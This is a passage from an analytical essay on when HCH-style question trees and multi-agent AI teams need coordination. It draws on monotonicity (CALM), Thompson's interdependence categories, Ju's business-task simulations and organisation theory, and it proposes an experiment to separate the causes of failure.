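"Coordination" here means only waiting for confirmation that no more data is coming. The deadlock detectors never have to do this, though they send each other plenty of data. Siblings in weak HCH can't exchange data, so they can fail at a monotone task because one of them has a fact that another needs. The parent can fix this by putting the fact into a new question, and no one has to withdraw anything.

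A parent also does some coordinating just by waiting for its answers. When the conference root compared three conditional answers, its best plan was the small venue with the basic programme until the second answer arrived. Choosing the best plan is therefore not monotone, but the root could do it safely because it had asked three questions and knew when it had all the answers. So for non-monotone tasks, the CALM theorem implies that some node has to wait for the conflicting parts and settle them, not that weak HCH must fail.

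### Feedback that adds and feedback that withdraws

Ju connects Thompson's categories to the theorem by defining monotone tasks in terms of acceptable outcomes. Let Obs(*H*) be the set of outcomes that are acceptable after a history *H*, meaning everything that has happened so far. A task is monotone if, whenever *H*<sub>2</sub> continues *H*<sub>1</sub>,

for every *o* in Obs(*H*<sub>1</sub>) there is an *o*′ in Obs(*H*<sub>2</sub>) with *o* ≤ *o*′

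where *o* ≤ *o*′ means that *o*′ keeps everything in *o* and may add to it. In other words, people can always build on an acceptable outcome without undoing part of it.

Ju's bridge theorem shows that pooled tasks are monotone, and that sequential tasks are monotone as long as each worker receives the earlier output before starting. The proofs are short because the definitions already include most of what the proofs need. For instance, Ju counts a task as pooled only if its parts are monotone and their outputs can always be merged. In practice, the hard part is deciding whether a real task meets these conditions.

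The theorem doesn't give a single answer for reciprocal tasks, because they can involve two kinds of feedback. Suppose two workers are listing possible speakers, and each name reminds the other worker of someone new. Each depends on the other, but neither has to cross out a name, so the task is monotone. A root in weak HCH could do it by showing the combined list to new workers until no one had anything to add. If one worker could veto the other's speakers, the feedback would force the other to withdraw names, and the task would no longer be monotone.

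Sequential work can change category in the same way. A reviewer who only adds comments to a finished report leaves earlier work intact, but one who can reject the report may undo the work of everyone before them. So you can't tell whether a task needs coordination just from knowing that it is reciprocal. Thompson's prediction needs correcting, because a tree should be able to handle loops in which people only add to each other's work.

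The loops between Ada and Ben show the difference too. If each speaks only when the other does, the root can start with nobody confirmed and add a speaker once their partner is confirmed. It adds nobody and stops at "neither will speak", a definite answer that may not be true. If Ben instead speaks exactly when Ada doesn't, each update forces the root to withdraw an earlier answer, so it never settles on one.

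Tasks with more than one right answer cause a further problem for Ju's definition. Suppose 3 May and 10 May are both good dates for the conference. Either date stays acceptable as the organisers learn more, so the task is monotone by Ju's definition. But if the venue worker books 3 May and the programme worker invites people for 10 May, the plan fails. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) adds the missing condition that any two acceptable outcomes must have an acceptable outcome that builds on both. Hellerstein also notes that the original proof of the CALM theorem covered only a restricted kind of database program, although people often cite the theorem as a general rule.

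### Five questions about the conference

Few managers will check a task against a formal definition, so Ju also gives five plain-language tests. A "yes" to any of the first four classifies a task as non-monotone. If all four answers are "no", the fifth decides. The original split of the conference, with one worker for each choice, gives these answers:

| Test | Answer for the conference |
|---|---|
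| Do the parts draw on a shared, limited resource? | Yes, the budget of 100 |
| Do the rules require something to be absent? | Yes, there must be no programme that needs a larger venue |
| Can one worker's output make another's acceptable output wrong? | Yes, booking the medium venue rules out the star programme |
| Does a correct output depend on what exactly another worker produced? | Yes, the programme worker needs to know which venue |
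| Can all the outputs always be combined? | No, the large venue and the star programme cost 140 |

The tests correctly predict that isolated workers will have trouble. They also classify the work of the three conditional workers as monotone, because each question fixes the venue and the money left. So the tests' result depends on how the root divides up the conference planning.

The first test is too strict in some cases, such as the conference with a budget of 140, where both workers can have their first choice. Ju designed the tests to err on the strict side because he thinks unnecessary coordination is a less serious mistake than missing coordination.

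The fourth test is harder to defend. Taken literally, it also applies to ordinary sequential work, since nobody can calculate 15,057 × 100 without the exact answer to the previous question. Ju himself classifies a product review as monotone with ordering, even though each stage must refer to the previous stage's findings. The test makes sense only when subquestions depend on each other.

### How often work needs coordination

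Ju applied this method to 65 business workflows from a catalogue by the American Productivity & Quality Center. He classified 48 of them (74%) as monotone, including nine that needed only the right order. The other 17 all involved dividing a limited resource, such as money, staff or stock.

He then used GPT-4.1 mini to classify 13,417 tasks from O\*NET, an American database of what people do in their jobs. The model labelled only 42% of them as monotone, and the share ranged from 32% in management to 52% in the sciences. Its labels had closely matched Ju's own on the 65 workflows, but this shows only that the model can apply his judgement consistently, not that his judgement is right. O\*NET also describes tasks done by one worker, so the model had to infer how a team would divide them.

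Ju uses these shares to estimate how much an organisation could save by coordinating only where it has to. Let *f* be the share of tasks that need coordination, and *c* the cost of a coordinated task relative to an uncoordinated one. If the organisation coordinates everything, the avoidable share of its spending is

*T* = (1 − *f*)(*c* − 1) / *c*

For example, suppose 26 of 100 tasks need coordination, and coordination triples a task's cost from 1 to 3. The total cost is 300 if every task is coordinated and 152 if only those 26 are, a saving of about 49%. Ju's estimates of the saving range from 24% to 57%. He calls them upper limits because real organisations already coordinate some work more closely than other work.

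We can't infer from these percentages how often a question tree would fail. Hard research questions may be very different from processing invoices, and a few non-monotone steps can decide whether a whole project succeeds.

### What the simulations tested

To illustrate the theory, Ju gave ten of the business tasks to teams of three to five AI agents. Four tasks were monotone, two needed only ordering, and four were non-monotone. He used GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each task ten times per model both with and without coordination.

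Without coordination, each agent saw only its own part of the task, and a program joined the outputs under headings. On the two ordered tasks, each agent also received the output of the one before. With coordination, an orchestrator (a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini) planned the work, reviewed the outputs and reconciled conflicts. These were the results without coordination:

| Kind of task | Share of valid results |
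|---|---|
| Four monotone tasks | 100% for every task and model, except one at 90% |
| Product review in stages | 100% for all three models |
| Passing on support tickets | 100%, 60% and 70% |
| Four non-monotone tasks | 0% for all three models |

Ju reports that the orchestrator substantially restored validity on the four non-monotone tasks, but gives no success rates for those runs. The coordinated teams used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens. The increase was often nearly as large on monotone tasks, where there was little or nothing to gain.

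The split between 0% and nearly 100% is striking, but the 120 failed runs are weaker evidence for it than 120 independent runs would be. They come from only four tasks and three models, and Ju set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so ten runs of the same task may be close to ten copies of one result.

All four tasks also required the agents to divide a limited resource: a budget of $50 million, 200 points of programming work, the hours on two production lines, or 25 new jobs. Agents who each ask for what their own department wants will naturally exceed a tight limit, just as the conference workers did. None of the tasks tested whether parts fit together in other ways, which was the harder problem for the pairs of programmers in CooperBench.

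A result on these four tasks counted as valid if it included every department and the total stayed within the limit, even if the split was poor. The large venue with the basic programme, worth 12, would pass this check. So would the result from a root that gave each of the five divisions a fixed $10 million before any of them started, with no coordination afterwards.

The 0% also isn't the score that HCH would get, because the uncoordinated teams, like the independent teams in Kim and colleagues' study, had no root to read their answers and act on them. A root that saw five requests adding up to more than $50 million could reduce some of them or ask each division what it would give up. Even the simplest weak HCH has a root, which makes it closer in this respect to the coordinated teams.

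How much closer depends on what the orchestrator did. In the main text, Ju says it passed outputs between agents and reconciled them. In the supplement, he mentions passing outputs only for the sequential tasks. If the supplement is accurate, the departments never saw each other's requests, and one parent reconciled them alone. That would be mildly encouraging for weak HCH. But the orchestrator also planned the assignments and reviewed the results, and Ju didn't test these jobs separately, so we can't tell which one made the difference.

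To check how far his categories depended on the way he had divided the work, Ju reclassified ten of the workflows under a different reasonable division, and three changed category. Two involved sharing out a resource and became monotone when each group received its share in advance. The third, the product review, stopped being monotone when later stages could reject the work of earlier ones. A prediction about a question tree therefore has to specify the split as well as the question. Giving out shares in advance can also make the result worse, as it did when the conference root gave 40 to the venue and 60 to the programme.

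### Measuring dependence

Organisation theorists criticised Thompson's categories long before anyone applied them to AI. McCann and Ferry (1979), in *An approach for assessing and managing inter-unit interdependence*, wanted to make interdependence measurable. They defined it by the effect one unit's actions have on another, and broke it down into several dimensions, such as how many resources the units exchange and how often.

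Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, criticised both approaches. They argued that Thompson's categories can rank work but can't show how much more dependent one pair of units is than another. They repeated earlier critics' question of whether three pooled links are more or less than one reciprocal link. McCann and Ferry's measure produces an amount, but it counts exchanges and misses cases where the right action for one unit depends on what the other does. For example, a factory may receive all its materials and still have to stop work because they came on the wrong day.

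Victor and Blackburn describe Thompson's reciprocal category as work that passes from one unit to another and back. Ju classifies the departments in his simulations as reciprocal too, but they only ask for money or staff from the same pool and don't pass work to each other. Even if his results are correct, we may not learn much from them about Thompson's category.

Victor and Blackburn's alternative is to look at how a unit's results change with its own actions and with the other unit's. They separate three influences:

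- *R* is the effect of the unit's own choice.
- *F* is the effect of the other unit's choice, whatever the first unit does.
- *B* is the effect of how well the two choices match.

The unit's dependence on the other is then

(*F*² + *B*²) / (*R*² + *F*² + *B*²)

which runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence. Pooled work involves only *R*, sequential work adds *F*, and reciprocal work adds *B*.

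We can try this on part of the conference by comparing two venues and two programmes. If a plan that the organisers can't afford is worth nothing, the values are:

| | Medium venue | Large venue |
|---|---|---|
| Basic programme | 10 | 12 |
| Good programme, budget 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Good programme, budget 140 | 16 | 18 |

With a budget of 100, the programme worker's own choice makes an average difference of 3 and the venue makes a difference of 7. The matching pairs (medium with good, large with basic) are worth 9 more on average than the other two. The worker's dependence is therefore (7² + 9²)/(3² + 7² + 9²) = 130/139, or about 0.94. With a budget of 140, the three differences are 6, 2 and 0, and the dependence falls to 0.10.

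So the index detects a difference that Ju's first test misses. For question trees, *B* is the most useful part of the index. If it is zero, the better programme is the same whichever venue the other worker chooses, so workers with the same goal can decide separately. However, calculating the index requires knowing the value of every combination. It is good for designing an experiment, but a root that already had these values could simply pick the best plan.

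UC Riverside (2020) reports a different criticism from organisation researchers, who say that designing an organisation around its tasks works when managers know all the tasks before work starts. In research and development, people often don't. The root has this problem when it learns about the star programme's venue requirement halfway through, and no classification of the original questions would have revealed that requirement.

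### Predicting what a copy will do

Even when two choices affect each other, the people making them may not need to talk. Drivers who meet on a narrow road each need to know which side the other will take, but they rarely discuss it because both know the rule. Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen (2012), in *Organization design*, base their account of coordination on this kind of predictive knowledge, focusing on who has to predict whose actions. They distinguish dependence between tasks from dependence between the people doing them, and argue that even people who depend on each other need not exchange information.

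This should favour HCH, because probably no one can predict Hugh better than another copy of Hugh. Suppose the root gives both conference workers the full table and asks each to find the best overall plan but report only their own part of it. Both find "medium and good", so the venue worker reports "medium" and the programme worker reports "good". Their answers combine into the best plan even though they exchanged no messages. They would probably also agree on a date if both saw the same list of dates in the same question.

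But each worker has now solved the whole problem, which factored cognition is supposed to avoid. If the venue worker sees only the venues, knowing exactly how Hugh thinks isn't enough to predict which programme an identical copy would choose, because the venue worker hasn't seen the list of programmes. To predict a sibling's answer, a worker needs the sibling's question and whatever information the sibling found while answering it.

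Shared rules can replace some of this knowledge. If every Hugh knows that nobody spends more than an equal share, each can count on having 50. But an equal split that suits this conference may not suit another.

Identical workers can also be at a disadvantage when they need to do different things, as Riedl's ten agents did. Language models fall somewhere between Hugh's copies and ordinary colleagues. Two calls to one model have the same abilities but may still give different answers because of differences in wording or randomness.

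### Other reasons a tree might fail

Even if trees fail more often on tasks that Ju calls non-monotone, something else about those tasks could be responsible.

A weak model may fail however the task is structured. The ticket task needed only ordering, so it should have worked without an orchestrator, but the two Claude models got it right only 60% and 70% of the time. Ju attributes this to the models' abilities. Kim and colleagues likewise found that a single agent's success rate best predicted whether a team would help. Ability and structure can also interact, since a stronger worker might mention a venue requirement that nobody asked about.

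Each part of a task adds a small chance of error, so the total risk grows with the number of parts, even in entirely pooled work. Reciprocal tasks often need more calls, so if a study compares short pooled tasks with long reciprocal ones, researchers could mistake an effect of length for an effect of structure.

**Undetected errors.** In the programming relay, 41 players failed because of the wrong line, without any mutual dependence. How often a tree fails may depend more on whether a parent can spot its workers' mistakes than on how many they make.

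Ju's test gives the same result for one shared quantity as for ten, although ten can require thousands of times as many conditional questions. The number of questions also depends on how the quantities connect, as it did on the railway line.

Another possibility is the number of choices that people must make in sequence. Hellerstein (2026), in *On the Complexity of Determinations*, calls the minimum number of sequential stages the determination depth. He studies chains in which each choice must fit the previous one. Suppose a chain has ten choices with three options each, and each option fits only one of the three options for the next choice. Workers who choose one at a time, each seeing the previous choice, always complete a consistent chain in ten stages.

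If the workers have only five stages, they have to make at least five of the choices without seeing the one before. Each guess has a one in three chance of fitting, so the whole chain works at most 1 time in 3<sup>5</sup> = 243. For a good chance of success, the workers would need to build a couple of hundred chains in parallel. In general, with *k* choices, *d* stages and *m* options of which *s* fit, the number of chains needed grows as (*m*/*s*)<sup>*k*−*d*</sup>.

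This is a more exact form of the tree's choice between asking questions in order and asking about many possibilities at once. It suggests that a tree with few levels and few calls would do badly on a long chain of decisions, even if each decision were trivial. The calculation assumes that workers commit to an option without being able to predict the previous choice. The railway teams avoided the problem by reporting a cost for every combination instead of committing to one.

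### An experiment that could separate them

The best way to compare these explanations is to vary only the interdependence. The conference example comes close to this. Its two versions, with budgets of 100 and 140, have the same tables, number of calls and question lengths. Isolated workers make the same choices in both, but only the budget of 140 covers them.

Researchers could generate several hundred pairs of problems like this, each with a tight version and a loose one, and compute the best plan for each problem. Half the pairs could vary how much of a resource is available, and the other half whether the parts have to fit together. In a pair of the second kind, the star programme could need the large venue in the tight version and a projector, which every venue has, in the loose one. Ju's simulations had no tasks of this second kind.

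They would also need some sequential problems, in which a fixed rule determines the venue and only the programme has to adapt. Asking the subquestions in the right order should be enough to solve these. Loops in which workers only add to each other's lists would test Ju's correction to Thompson, because a parent that passes the lists along should be able to handle these loops without anyone withdrawing a name.

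Each problem would then go to several kinds of team with the same total number of tokens:

1. Isolated workers whose answers a program joins together.
2. Isolated workers and a parent that reads their answers and decides.
3. The same, but the parent can ask new workers conditional questions.
4. The same, but the parent can return to earlier workers.
5. Workers who can message each other, with a program joining their final answers.
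6. One worker with the whole problem.

Comparing the first two teams would show how much a parent achieves just by reconciling answers, and comparing the first and fifth would show what communication achieves without a parent. Ju's orchestrator combined reconciliation and communication. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with a larger token limit, because HCH has unlimited labour.

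Researchers would learn the most by measuring whether each worker answered their question correctly. If the workers chose "large" and "star" correctly and the plan still failed, the cause was the split or the way the parent combined the answers. If a worker misread a price, the cause was an ordinary error. To study undetected errors directly, the researchers could replace a few right answers with wrong ones and see how often the parent notices.

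They could vary the other factors separately, by using models of different ability, adding parts that don't interact, and increasing the number of shared quantities in a chain or in a tightly connected group. Each explanation leads to a different pattern:

| If failures mostly come from | The results should show |
|---|---|
| Interdependence | Tight versions fail much more often than loose ones, even when every worker answered correctly |
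| Model ability | Weaker models fail more often on both versions, with little difference between the two |
| Task length | Failures increase with the number of parts, including parts that don't interact |
| Undetected errors | Failures mostly follow wrong answers that the parent accepted |
| Shared quantities | Failures increase with the number of links, especially in tightly connected groups |

With 400 pairs, the standard error of the difference in success rates would be at most about 3.5 percentage points, so a real gap of 10 points would be fairly easy to detect. Several of these causes probably operate at once, so the researchers should also check which ones best predict results on new problems. They should score plans by value as well as validity. Otherwise a team that always stopped at the plan worth 12 would look as good as one that found the plan worth 16.

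People who haven't seen the results should classify the problems, using a split the researchers fixed beforehand. In a second round, the root could divide each problem itself, and some links between the parts could appear only in documents that a worker has to read. Ju's theory predicts little about that round, because nobody can classify a dependence they haven't noticed. If trees did well in the first round and badly in the second, the main obstacle would be finding out what the parts share, and better ways of reconciling known conflicts wouldn't remove it.
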